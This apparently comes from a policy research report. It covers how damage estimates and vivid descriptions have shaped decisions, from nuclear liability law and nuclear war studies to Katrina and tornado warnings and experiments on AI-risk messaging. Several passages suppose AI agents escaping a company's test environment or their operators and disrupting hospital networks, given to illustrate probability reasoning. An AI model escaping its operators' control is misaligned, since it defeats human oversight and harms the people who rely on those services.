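If WASH-740 had changed the law, the change should appear in the ceiling, because the ceiling and the study's damage estimates were both sums of money. The highest estimate rose 35-fold in ten months, but the ceiling did not change. Insurance and government money together would have covered about 8% of the damage from the worst accident in the study, unless Congress voted for more.

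The bills that Price and Anderson introduced in January 1957, two months before the study was ready, were almost identical to the one their committee had approved in 1956. The main additions were public safety reports and compulsory hearings for each reactor, which Anderson wanted after a dispute over the AEC's decision to license an experimental reactor despite doubts among its own safety advisers. A preliminary report by lawyers at Columbia University in March 1956 probably had more influence on the insurance provisions than the study did. The lawyers argued that the government owed the public compensation for damage from a programme it was promoting. Mazuzan and Walker credit their report with helping to change the question from how to protect companies to how to protect the public as well.

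Industry was also pressing Congress to act. On the second day of the March 1957 hearings, General Electric's Francis McCune told the committee that the company would stop work on a large power station in Illinois if the bill failed. A Pennsylvania congressman replied that "this committee has the ball and we have to carry it". After that, Congress would very likely have passed the bill even without a study from Brookhaven.

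WASH-740 may have made the decision easier to defend. It confirmed that an accident could cost far more than private insurers would cover, while the experts' low probabilities suggested that the government would never have to pay. But Chet Holifield, the committee's only dissenter, relied on the report more than any other legislator. He argued that the government could be liable for billions of dollars, and wanted reactors built on isolated sites. The House had trouble keeping a quorum during the debate, then passed the bill by voice vote.

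### The update that stayed in a drawer

WASH-740 was more useful to opponents of nuclear power than to Congress. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock 2021), a history by the regulator's historian, quotes a later AEC chair, Dixy Lee Ray, calling the report an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Brookhaven's new results were worse, because companies were now building larger reactors that contained more radioactive material. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

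The AEC hoped a low probability would put these figures in context, and hired a research company to calculate one from the short operating record. The company could show only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in 500 years of operation. At that maximum rate, a country with 1,000 reactors would have two such accidents a year. A second method, which relied more on judgement, gave odds so low that a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's staff decided both sets of numbers were useless, and the agency published nothing.

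Congress was again considering a bill, this time to extend the Price-Anderson Act. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (Johnson, 1990) reports what the AEC officially told the Joint Committee about the results. In a letter of 18 June 1965, the AEC's chair gave a general warning instead of figures, writing that damage "would not be less and under some circumstances would be substantially more" than in the earlier study. The Senate approved the extension on 31 August without debate, and the House followed in September by 337 votes to 30. Holifield, who had used the original figures against the Act, now chaired the Joint Committee and supported the extension.

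The AEC had a respectable reason to hesitate, because it had no credible probability to publish with the estimate of 45,000 deaths, and newspapers would have printed the estimate anyway. But it had published WASH-740 in 1957 with the same weakness. Its incentives were different then, because a frightening figure showed why companies needed government insurance. By 1965 the insurance existed, and a higher figure would mostly have helped people who thought the liability ceiling was too low or the reactors too close to cities. The AEC was responsible for both the safety and the growth of the industry, so it was badly placed to decide whether to publish.

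Secrecy didn't work well either. *The Nation* published an article about the missing study in October 1965, a month after the House vote. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska later asked for the study, and the AEC refused but promised a new one. It released the 1965 papers in June 1973, after further requests that spring. By then its critics could object to eight years of concealment as well as to the figures.

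### A law that waited for a probability

The new study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. The experts traced the chains of failures in valves, pumps and power supplies that could lead to an accident, then combined the probability of each step. Congress was again deciding whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, and in 1974 both houses passed bills that would have let Congress cancel the extension if Rasmussen's final report found the chance of a major accident too high. President Ford refused to sign a law with that condition, so Congress waited for the report, declared it satisfactory and passed the extension again. According to a White House memo from the Ford Library (1975), the new version gradually moved the cost of coverage from the government to private sources.

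This is much better evidence of influence than the events of 1957, because legislators said in advance which finding would change their decision. It is less clear that they should have trusted the finding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, ordered an outside review in 1977. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the reviewers praised Rasmussen's method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and criticised the "soothing tones" of a summary that left out how uncertain the probabilities were. The NRC accepted the criticism in 1979, more than three years after Congress had extended the Act.

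Rasmussen's method has since recovered its reputation, and the study identified weaknesses that later contributed to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Still, the nuclear authorities withheld alarming figures because of their uncertainty, then published reassuring ones with too much confidence. Governments that promote their AI industries could easily do the same, particularly if the officials who estimate the risk report to the ministers responsible for growth.

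### A nuclear war in comprehensible terms

The second report came from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked for Congress and had no weapons programme to defend. Before that report, in the mid-1970s, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee surprisingly low estimates of the deaths in a limited nuclear war. The committee asked OTA to examine them, and its panel found that they rested on unreasonable assumptions, according to *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*, a news item from the American Institute of Physics. The committee later wrote, in a letter OTA reprinted, that this review had led to "substantially improved analyses" by the Pentagon.

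That letter requested a larger study, so the committee had a reason to praise the first one. Even so, the effect is plausible and easy to trace. The Pentagon had specifically claimed that a limited war would kill relatively few people, and outside experts could redo the calculation.

The committee wanted the larger study to put "abstract measures of strategic power into more comprehensible terms". The result, the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), describes four kinds of attack, each in a Soviet and an American version.

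| Attack | Estimated effects |
|---|---|
| One city (Detroit or Leningrad), with one large weapon or ten small ones | From 220,000 dead and 420,000 injured to 2.5 million dead and 1.1 million injured |
| Oil refineries, with ten missiles | In the US, 64% of refining capacity lost and about 5 million dead; in the Soviet Union, 73% and about 1 million |
| The other side's nuclear forces | Up to 20 million dead |
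| Military and economic targets, with much of the attacker's arsenal | Tens of millions dead within weeks, and perhaps tens of millions more later |

The range for a single city is wide because the analysts varied the weapons, and because the outcome also depends on the time of day, the weather, the height of the explosion and the population's preparations. They also tried to describe a small bomb set off by terrorists, but reported that they could not work out its effects in a city from research on military weapons.

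*The Effects of Nuclear War* describes how an attack on refineries would change daily life, as well as the deaths and lost capacity. The United States might have to ban commuting by car, so people in the suburbs would have to move house or walk a long way to a bus stop. Soviet factory workers might have to do the work of tractors by hand. A senator could use such details to question officials about rationing or transport, which would be difficult with a death toll alone.

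The analysts' first finding was that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those they had calculated. Military planners counted blast damage but ignored the fires the blast would start, because fire depends on weather and building construction. Their totals were therefore probably too low. Anyone scoring the impact of an AI disaster could make the same mistake by counting the hours that hospital computers are down but leaving out the effects of people losing trust in them.

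### Charlottesville

OTA also commissioned a short story, Nan Randall's "Charlottesville", about a small Virginia city that no bomb hits. Refugees from Washington and Richmond arrive in large numbers, food and medicine run short, and people fall ill from radiation. Residents come to resent the newcomers, and the local authorities struggle to ration what is left.

OTA included the story to give readers a more concrete idea of what survivors would face, and cautioned that it was only one of many possibilities. This was a sensible use of fiction, because the analysts had found that conditions would keep getting worse for some time after the war, as stocks ran out and machines wore out, but couldn't quantify the social side of that decline. Randall could show it through one city without claiming to predict it. The story was an appendix, and the main text gave the estimates and their uncertainties,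 so readers could check how far the plot agreed with the analysis. Britain's foresight scenarios for AI have no such estimates alongside them.

### The SALT II treaty

The Foreign Relations Committee wanted the study as background for SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. OTA published it in May 1979, in time for the committee's hearings that summer. The two presidents signed the treaty in June, and in November the committee narrowly recommended it to the full Senate. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

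Without a vote, it is hard to know whether the report changed any senator's position, but it probably would not have changed many. SALT II would have left each side with 2,250 missiles and bombers. In OTA's refinery case, ten missiles were enough to kill about 5 million Americans. A supporter of the treaty could conclude that any limit was welcome, and an opponent could conclude that a limit of 2,250 was pointless. Senators mostly argued about whether the treaty favoured the Soviet Union and whether American intelligence could detect cheating, and neither question could be answered with casualty estimates.

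The Office of Technology Assessment study outlasted the treaty debate. A commercial publisher reprinted it in 1984, with two papers from a planned second volume that had never come out.

### When legislators could use the figures

Congressional committees requested each of these reports and were waiting for them, whereas the German coronavirus scenario reached the Bundestag as part of an annual series. WASH-740 went to the Joint Committee when it was about to hold hearings on the subject. But the same committee asked for the 1965 update and apparently settled for one sentence about it. Commissioning a report is of limited use if the committee would rather not see the answer, and the Joint Committee was almost as eager as the AEC for nuclear power to grow.

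A pending bill helps a report influence legislation only if the report's figures arrive before the parties finish bargaining. In 1957, the figures came nearly a year after the main parties had agreed on the ceiling. In 1974 and 1975, Congress waited for the report before deciding. Congress also ordered RAND's catastrophic risk assessment, but no bill depended on it.

The figures also have to fit the decision. Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war are little help in deciding how many missiles a treaty should allow, whereas estimates of damage in dollars are useful for writing an insurance law. The closest AI equivalent to the Price-Anderson Act would be a law setting how much insurance AI developers must carry and what happens above that limit. Legislators would have to put a dollar amount in it, and an official damage estimate would be a better basis for that amount than the midpoint between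 zero and a billion dollars. The companies would have their own figures ready, as the nuclear industry did.

### The Day After

The American public's most vivid account of a nuclear war was a television film, *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. It is about an attack on Kansas City and the people living nearby. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched, and that 62% of the households using a television at the time were tuned to it. No risk register or congressional report has had an audience close to that size.

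Many people expected the television film *The Day After* to turn the public against the arms race. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, tested this with random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. The interviews were only a few hours apart, so other news was unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups, but people who had just finished the film had not yet discussed it with anyone. The article's title mentions "unexpected results", and reports of several polls at the time gave the impression that the film had little effect on views about government policy.

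Psychologists who asked different questions found larger effects. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more, and their feelings about it and estimates of how likely it was changed. So did their beliefs about whether they would survive or want to, and their intentions to take part in anti-nuclear activities. Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, so the publicity and arguments around the film may have mattered as much as the film, although other events in those weeks could have contributed. Laboratory experiments on vivid descriptions can separate such causes better than a survey of a national event.

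The two sets of results are compatible, because a viewer could become much more afraid of nuclear war and still support the same policy. Almost everyone already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. The political disagreement was about how to prevent it, and the film's destruction of Kansas City was not evidence that a freeze on nuclear weapons would work better than a stronger deterrent.

President Reagan watched the film at Camp David before the broadcast. In a diary entry quoted by Mental Floss, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He also concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war", which was already his policy.

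Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, makes a much larger claim for the film, arguing that the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of it, led to a "stark reversal" in the president's language and policy towards the Soviet Union. Reagan did become more conciliatory from January 1984. But in autumn 1983 the Soviet Union had also shot down a Korean airliner, and a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders, so it is hard to tell how much the film contributed. If it did influence him, the case resembles that of George W. Bush and the book on the 1918 pandemic.

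## Weather warnings that state the damage to expect

Impact notices reach people who can act on them within hours, and severe weather is common enough for researchers to test the notices' wording during real storms. The best-known one is a bulletin the US National Weather Service issued on 28 August 2005, the day before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana.

### The Katrina bulletin

The forecast office for New Orleans and Baton Rouge, in Slidell, sent the bulletin at 10:11 on a Sunday morning. It predicted that "most of the area will be uninhabitable for weeks", perhaps longer. Roofs and walls would fail in at least half of well-built homes, and the wind would destroy every wood-framed low-rise apartment building. Power cuts would last for weeks, and water shortages would "make human suffering incredible by modern standards".

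Most of this text came from a template that forecasters in Tampa, Florida, had prepared in the 1990s, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Assessment Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The television station Bay News 9 later reported that Robert Ricks, a forecaster in the New Orleans office, made a few edits and sent it. With a Category 5 hurricane a day away, a forecaster has little time to work out what the wind will do to gabled roofs and power poles, and might hesitate to write such alarming sentences alone. The template could easily have been lost, because the agency had not moved it from an older program to the newer one. The assessment recommended moving it and agreeing the wording with local emergency managers in advance.

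A meteorologist writing for UGA Extension, the University of Georgia's outreach service, recalled that some people, including news agencies, thought the bulletin was a hoax because it was so extreme. National news outlets then shared it widely, according to WBRZ's *The urgent warning before Katrina that changed weather forecasts* (2025).

The National Weather Service, judging its own work, called the bulletin "highly effective" in reinforcing the advice to evacuate. *Hurricane Katrina*, by its parent agency, NOAA, gives NOAA's forecasts and warnings much of the credit for an evacuation rate of nearly 80% in New Orleans, about double the usual rate. Nobody knows how much the bulletin contributed. The assessment team spoke to more than 40 emergency managers and journalists but did not survey residents. The interviews are therefore good evidence that officials found the text useful, but weak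 evidence that it made anyone leave.

Residents had several other reasons to go. The National Hurricane Center had put New Orleans under a hurricane watch on Saturday morning and a hurricane warning that night. Its director, Max Mayfield, telephoned the city's mayor and the governors of Louisiana and Mississippi, according to NOAA's *Katrina*. At 11 a.m. on Sunday, 49 minutes after the bulletin, the mayor ordered the city's first mandatory evacuation. Louisiana officials estimated that evacuating the city took 48 to 72 hours, but Katrina made landfall about 20 hours after the bulletin. Many of the people who got out had probably decided to go before Ricks sent the bulletin.

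NOAA has described the bulletin as "beseeching citizens to evacuate", but it contained no instruction to leave. Its only advice was to stay indoors once the strong winds began. It was also almost entirely about wind and did not mention flooding. The Hurricane Center warned that afternoon that some levees could overflow. The levees then failed, and water 15 to 20 feet deep covered about 80% of the city. Someone who had read only the bulletin could have decided to wait out the storm in a strong building on low ground.

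The prediction that most of the area would be uninhabitable for weeks came true in New Orleans, largely because of a flood that the template didn't cover. Katrina's winds had weakened from about 175 to 125 miles per hour by landfall, so if the levees had held, people might remember the bulletin as an exaggeration.

### Tornado warnings after Joplin

The Weather Service began routinely describing expected damage in its warnings after a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, on 22 May 2011. The tornado killed 158 people and injured more than 1,000, according to EARTH Magazine's *Tornado damage threat*. Gelino and Reed (2020) report that the Weather Service and the National Institute of Standards and Technology later concluded that better warnings would have saved lives.

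A hazard-only tornado warning contains the storm's position, direction and expected arrival time, and an instruction to take shelter. The wording is much the same whether the tornado will break branches or destroy a town. From 2014 to 2023, fewer than 2.5% of US tornadoes reached EF3 or higher on the six-level damage scale, but they caused 76.5% of tornado deaths.

Impact-based warnings add how forecasters know about the tornado, from radar or from someone who has seen it, and what damage to expect. There are three tiers:

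| Tier | Damage to expect |
|---|---|
| Base warning | Damage to roofs, windows and vehicles; some mobile homes destroyed |
| "Considerable" | Major damage to houses, with complete destruction possible |
| "Catastrophic", also called a tornado emergency | Destruction of whole neighbourhoods |

Five offices in Kansas and Missouri began the trial in 2012. It grew to 38 offices in 2013 and 46 in 2014 (Hudson, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2015, *Science that drives service*). The warnings were nationwide by January 2017 (Casteel, 2017, *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings on Shelter in Place Decisions*).

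Describing the expected damage can help because people may not know what a hazard's name means. Before Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, the weather agency issued accurate warnings on time. But a World Meteorological Organization mission found that people's poor knowledge of storm surges, in which wind pushes the sea ashore, had prevented or delayed evacuations.

### Perception, intention and behaviour

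A warning can change what people believe about a danger, what they say they would do about it, and what they actually do. Most researchers have measured the first two, because they can do so with an online survey about an imaginary storm. The main experiments compared warnings that described damage with warnings that did not, or varied the level of damage described.

| Experiment | Participants | Perceived risk | Intended action | Behaviour |
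|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tornado surveys, 2012 and 2013 | Residents of tornado-prone regions | Not tested | More protective action, up to a threshold | Not tested |
| US tornado experiments, published in 2016 | Students | Not tested | More sheltering | Not tested |
| New Zealand wind survey, 2015 | 1,364 | Higher | No clear increase | Not tested |
| Swiss thunderstorm survey, 2017 | 1,121 | Slightly higher | Slightly more protective action | Not tested |
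| Swiss wind warnings, 2018–2019 | 2,615 | Almost the same | Combined with behaviour | No difference |

In surveys for *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) randomly gave each participant one tornado warning from a range of severities and asked how they would respond. As the predicted damage increased, more people said they would protect themselves, up to a point. Beyond that point, fewer said they would shelter where they were and more said they would leave home for somewhere they thought was safer.

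Leaving can be more dangerous than staying. Around the time of the Joplin tornado, warnings came an average of only 13 minutes before a tornado touched down, and a car offers little protection. During the Oklahoma tornadoes of 2013, thousands of people fled by car despite years of official advice against it. The new tiers can't have caused this, because Oklahoma's forecast offices had not yet joined the trial, but it shows that people do flee, as some of the survey's participants said they would.

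But leaving is sensible for someone in a mobile home with a sturdy building close by, so the same description of damage can help one household and endanger another. Telling people in each kind of home where to go would probably help more than making the description more frightening.

In Casteel's *Communicating Increased Risk* (2016), participants played a plant manager deciding whether to send workers to shelter as a tornado warning unfolded. The two versions of the warning began identically, and participants made similar decisions at that stage. Once one version added text about the expected damage, its readers were more likely to choose shelter. The added text fairly clearly caused the difference, though its length could have contributed as well as its content. In 2014, Perreault, Houston and Wilkins tested frightening television and radio warnings and found that they had no effect on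 what people intended to do, and that participants considered the ordinary warnings more credible.

The clearest evidence that a warning can change perception without changing intention comes from New Zealand. In *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings*, Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018) gave half of their participants a warning based on wind speed and the other half one that described the likely damage. The second group felt more threatened and concerned, and understood the possible effects better, but was no more inclined to take protective action. Most of the possible actions were modest, such as driving carefully or tying down loose objects. Many people would do these things in any strong wind, so a better warning could make less difference.

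### Descriptions of damage and advice

The Swiss thunderstorm survey separated the damage to expect from advice on what to do, which warnings often combine. Weyrich (2020) describes the survey in the doctoral thesis *To act or not to act*, after first publishing the results with colleagues in 2018. Participants imagined they were hiking in the foothills of the Jura mountains when a thunderstorm warning reached their phone. Each person saw one of four versions of the warning, then rated statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree).

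| Content of the warning | "Concerned for my safety" | "Clear how to change my behaviour" | "I would stop the hike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only | 3.34 | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| Hazard and advice | 3.54 | 4.17 | 3.95 |
| Hazard and damage | 3.50 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| Hazard, damage and advice | 3.74 | 4.26 | 4.22 |

Adding both the expected damage and advice to a hazard-only warning raised the intention to stop by 0.36 points, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations, which is a modest effect. Adding only the damage raised it by 0.15 points and adding only advice by 0.09, but with about 280 people in each group, the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. The thesis reports an effect size of 1.31 for the hazard-only warning against the other three combined, but its own averages imply about 0.2.

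Advice did more than the damage description to make people feel they knew how to respond. Neither was clearly better at strengthening their intention to act, and combining the two worked best. Participants rated the longest warning the clearest, although some of the Swiss experts Weyrich interviewed had worried that too much information would overwhelm people. New Zealand's weather service, MetService, now includes both damage descriptions and advice in its warnings, according to its *Actions to take when Severe Weather is forecast*.

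The Katrina bulletin described the damage at length and gave one line of advice. Most official texts on AI give ordinary readers even less advice.

Another experiment in the thesis suggests that agreement between sources matters about as much as content. Participants saw two heavy rain warnings, presented as coming from different weather providers. Their average intention to protect themselves was 3.88 out of 5 when the warnings matched and 3.56 when both the maps and the text differed. People who saw the conflicting warnings were also more inclined to look for further information. The drop in intention is almost as large as the gain from adding damage and advice to the thunderstorm warning. Official risk documents are inconsistent in a similar way when two British agencies use "catastrophic" for different numbers of deaths.

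### A test during real storms

*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment run in the winter of 2018–2019 through a Swiss weather-warning smartphone app. When strong wind was on the way, the app randomly gave users a standard warning or one that also described the damage to expect, with a link to a short survey. The researchers analysed behaviour among the 1,426 people who said the warning was relevant to their safety or plans.

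About 61% of these people had already changed or cancelled an activity, another 30% planned to, and 9% intended to do nothing. The damage description made no detectable difference (p = 0.963). A sample of this size would very probably have shown an effect as large as the one in the thunderstorm survey.

Weyrich and colleagues suggest that a standard warning is enough to trigger action in a real storm because fear drives decisions. Their data make this doubtful, since most people were hardly afraid. Average concern was 2.00 out of 5 after the standard warning and 2.10 after the one that also described likely damage. A simpler explanation is that the added text was short and described damage that most adults could have guessed. For a moderate wind, it mentioned traffic delays, overturned objects and falling small branches. Both groups also received advice, and no very severe storm occurred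 that winter.

People also did more when the storm was closer, which the researchers took as further evidence that fear played a part. But their scale gave 4 or 5 points for actions people had already taken and only 2 or 3 for planned ones. Someone who answered ten hours before the wind arrived had little reason to have cancelled anything yet, and that alone would lower their score.

The experiment relied on self-reported behaviour from app users who chose to respond. It is still the best evidence here on the effect of damage descriptions outside a survey, and it found none for ordinary winds. Whether descriptions work for a storm that could destroy a neighbourhood is still unknown, and researchers could hardly withhold half of those warnings to find out.

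Standard warnings may also leave less room for improvement than their critics assume. In one survey of people who received a warning before the Joplin tornado, a year before the new wording was introduced, 77% had taken shelter. Some of the others may have had nowhere good to go. In coastal India, people's decisions about moving to a cyclone shelter depended partly on how comfortable the shelter had been last time and whether thieves had robbed their empty homes, problems that a more vivid warning would not fix.

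Recent work has not settled whether these warnings are effective. *Research gaps and challenges for impact-based forecasts and warnings* (Potter, Kox and colleagues, 2025) draws on international workshops where researchers and forecasters still listed effectiveness among the topics they needed to study. A meta-analysis by Theodorou, Milani and colleagues (2026) covers what shapes people's perception of natural hazards, but not how warnings change it. The New Zealand survey also showed that higher perceived risk is poor evidence that people will act.

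### False alarms

A detailed warning can be wrong in more ways than a vague one. If forecasters predict that a tornado will destroy a neighbourhood, it may miss the neighbourhood or do only minor damage there. Either way, residents may take the next warning less seriously. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is, but agencies have good reason to save their most severe wording for a few storms. The tiers help because a forecaster who is unsure of a tornado's strength can issue the base warning and upgrade it later.

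Forecasters can also say how likely the damage is. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* reports that psychologists at the University of Washington tested how false alarms affect people's willingness to take precautions, and concluded that warnings are most effective when they include a probability. A probability helps people see that a warning was not necessarily wrong if the storm misses them. If forecasters give a 30% chance of severe damage, they should expect no severe damage after seven in ten such warnings.

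Britain's Met Office chooses a yellow, amber or red warning by combining the likelihood of bad weather with its probable impact. Taylor (2023) notes in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response to severe weather warnings* that it did not give the public the likelihood separately. An amber warning could therefore mean a likely storm with moderate damage or an unlikely one with severe damage. The National Risk Register is more informative here because it gives readers both scores.

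### Risks without a date, a place or a precedent

Following a weather warning takes a small sacrifice over a short time. A hiker turns back, or a family spends an hour in the basement, and by evening they know whether it was necessary. People who act on an official account of a possible AI disaster have no set date by which they will know. Cox, Webster and Losee (2022), in *Discounting under Severe Weather Threat*, found that people give less weight to severe weather the further off it is. A delay of a month or more significantly changed their decisions about evacuating, and national risk assessments cover risks years or decades ahead.

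Weather also threatens a particular place, so people can leave, and each household can protect itself whatever its neighbours do. Few individuals could do much about an AI system that escaped its operators, beyond keeping some cash, water and a battery radio at home. Companies, officials and legislators would make most of the useful decisions. A survey asking people whether they would stop a hike does little to predict how a legislator would vote, so tests of messages about AI have to measure different outcomes, such as support for a law.

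The lack of a precedent affects the people who write AI warnings more than the people who read them. Forecasters in Tampa could fill a template with descriptions of failed roofs and snapped trees because engineers had inspected the damage from earlier hurricanes. The Weather Service can also compare thousands of warnings with what happened, then adjust its tiers. Officials describing a loss of control over AI have neither advantage. If nothing happened for ten years, they still wouldn't know whether their estimate had been too high.

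These differences mostly disappear once an AI incident has begun. If AI agents were disrupting payments or hospital computers, the event would have a date and identifiable victims, and people would need to know which services had failed, for how long, and what to do. Officials could write the warning text in advance, as the Tampa office did, and agree on it with hospitals, banks and broadcasters. They would also need a way to send it that didn't depend on the systems under attack. On the morning Katrina struck, a telecommunications failure in New Orleans cut off the Slidell office, and forecasters in Mobile, Alabama, issued its warnings for the next 22 days.

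## Experiments on what changes minds about AI risk

Nobody has seen a national AI disaster, so people who read a description of one have to judge how likely it is partly from the description. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how descriptions affect such judgements. More recently, researchers have tested messages about AI on members of the public and American legislators.

### Why detail makes an event seem more likely

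*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, people's habit of treating an event as likely if it comes to mind easily. Imagining something can also influence behaviour. Gregory and colleagues (1982) found that homeowners asked to imagine watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

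An official account of an AI disaster could work the same way. Someone who has just pictured a hospital without working computers may think such a failure is more likely, even though imagining it isn't evidence that it will happen.

People also judge an event more probable when a question spells out the ways it could happen, as Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths had natural causes. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. But listing accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes raised the estimate for unnatural deaths from 32% to 53%, though the true figure was about 8%.

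To test whether people were taking the list as a hint from the researchers, Tversky and Koehler asked participants what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of the participant's own phone number. A random digit contains no hint, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Detail can also lead people into a logical error. In experiments published in 1983, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at a forecasting conference about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher estimate, about 0.5% compared with 0.1%, although an invasion was only one of the ways that relations could break down. Students made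 the same mistake when they rated a Californian earthquake that caused a flood and drowned over 1,000 people as more likely than a flood anywhere in North America that drowned as many.

Readers can easily make this error with an AI scenario that has several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI agents escape from a company's test environment. If they escape, there is a 40% chance that they get into hospital networks, and if they get in, a 30% chance that they keep the hospitals offline for a week. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. But each step seems fairly plausible and leads naturally to the next, so a reader may estimate it at closer to 40%. Adding a fourth step might make the story more convincing, but it would lower the probability further.

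Details that get people to take a danger seriously may also mislead them about how likely it is. But if officials leave the details out, people may underestimate the danger because they can't think of the ways it could happen, as the students did with natural deaths.

The probability of one story is different from the probability of the kind of disaster it illustrates. If there were five independent routes to a week without hospital computers, each with a 6% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 27%. Officials who describe a single route in detail could publish both figures. An experiment would have to test whether readers use the figures or just remember the story.

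### Headlines about extinction

Some researchers and campaigners object to talk of human extinction because they think it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times, to keep the style consistent. Participants read five of these about existential risks, five about immediate risks or five about benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

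The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks the effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
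| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up by a single point. The effect is modest, but participants saw only five headlines. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. The only result supporting the distraction theory, the drop of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June.

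The capability ratings are ambiguous because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A higher rating could mean that people thought a catastrophe was more probable or only that they thought it was possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the February experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. They reported no follow-up, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

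*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from describing AI in human terms, reasonably notes that a government department with a fixed budget may move staff and money from one concern to another, even though individuals can worry about both at once. A survey of the public can't show whether departments do this.

The experiment is relevant to official documents because it shows that even short texts can make people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could be catastrophic. It doesn't test whether detail makes a text more persuasive, because the control group read nothing. A general statement that AI might end humanity could have worked just as well as a headline describing a specific scenario.

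### Extinction compared with jobs, children and the environment

Campaigners have compared messages about different AI harms to see which move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs scored highest on average, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

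Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest and public opinion, got a similar result for extinction in Britain. According to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 people and 11 arguments about AI. Environmental harm did most to increase willingness to act and extinction did least. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the index scores from the March 2026 trial:

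| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scale seems to give the most effective argument 100 and score the others relative to it, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence of willingness to act than a statement of intent, though signing a petition during a survey takes very little effort.

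Arguments about jobs did best in the American test but only moderately well in the British one. Differences between the countries may explain some of this, as may the questions. The Americans chose which message they found most motivating, while the British read an argument and then reported how willing they were to act. People may care a great deal about losing their jobs without thinking that a petition would help. In American focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

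These results can't show whether concrete messages work better than abstract ones, because the messages about jobs and extinction differ in subject as well as in how concrete they are. Most people think they are more likely to lose a job than to die in an AI takeover, so they might prefer the message about jobs even if both were equally detailed. A fair test would describe the same danger in general terms to one group and in detail to another.

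In the American study, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote messages on each theme using different tactics, including appeals to consensus and short stories. The theme mattered more than the tactic, and for jobs and children a plain statement of the risk did better than vivid storytelling. One story, about an AI therapist that left a user unsure what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. These results suggest that vividness alone isn't enough, but the evidence is weak because each combination of theme and tactic depended on the wording of one sentence.

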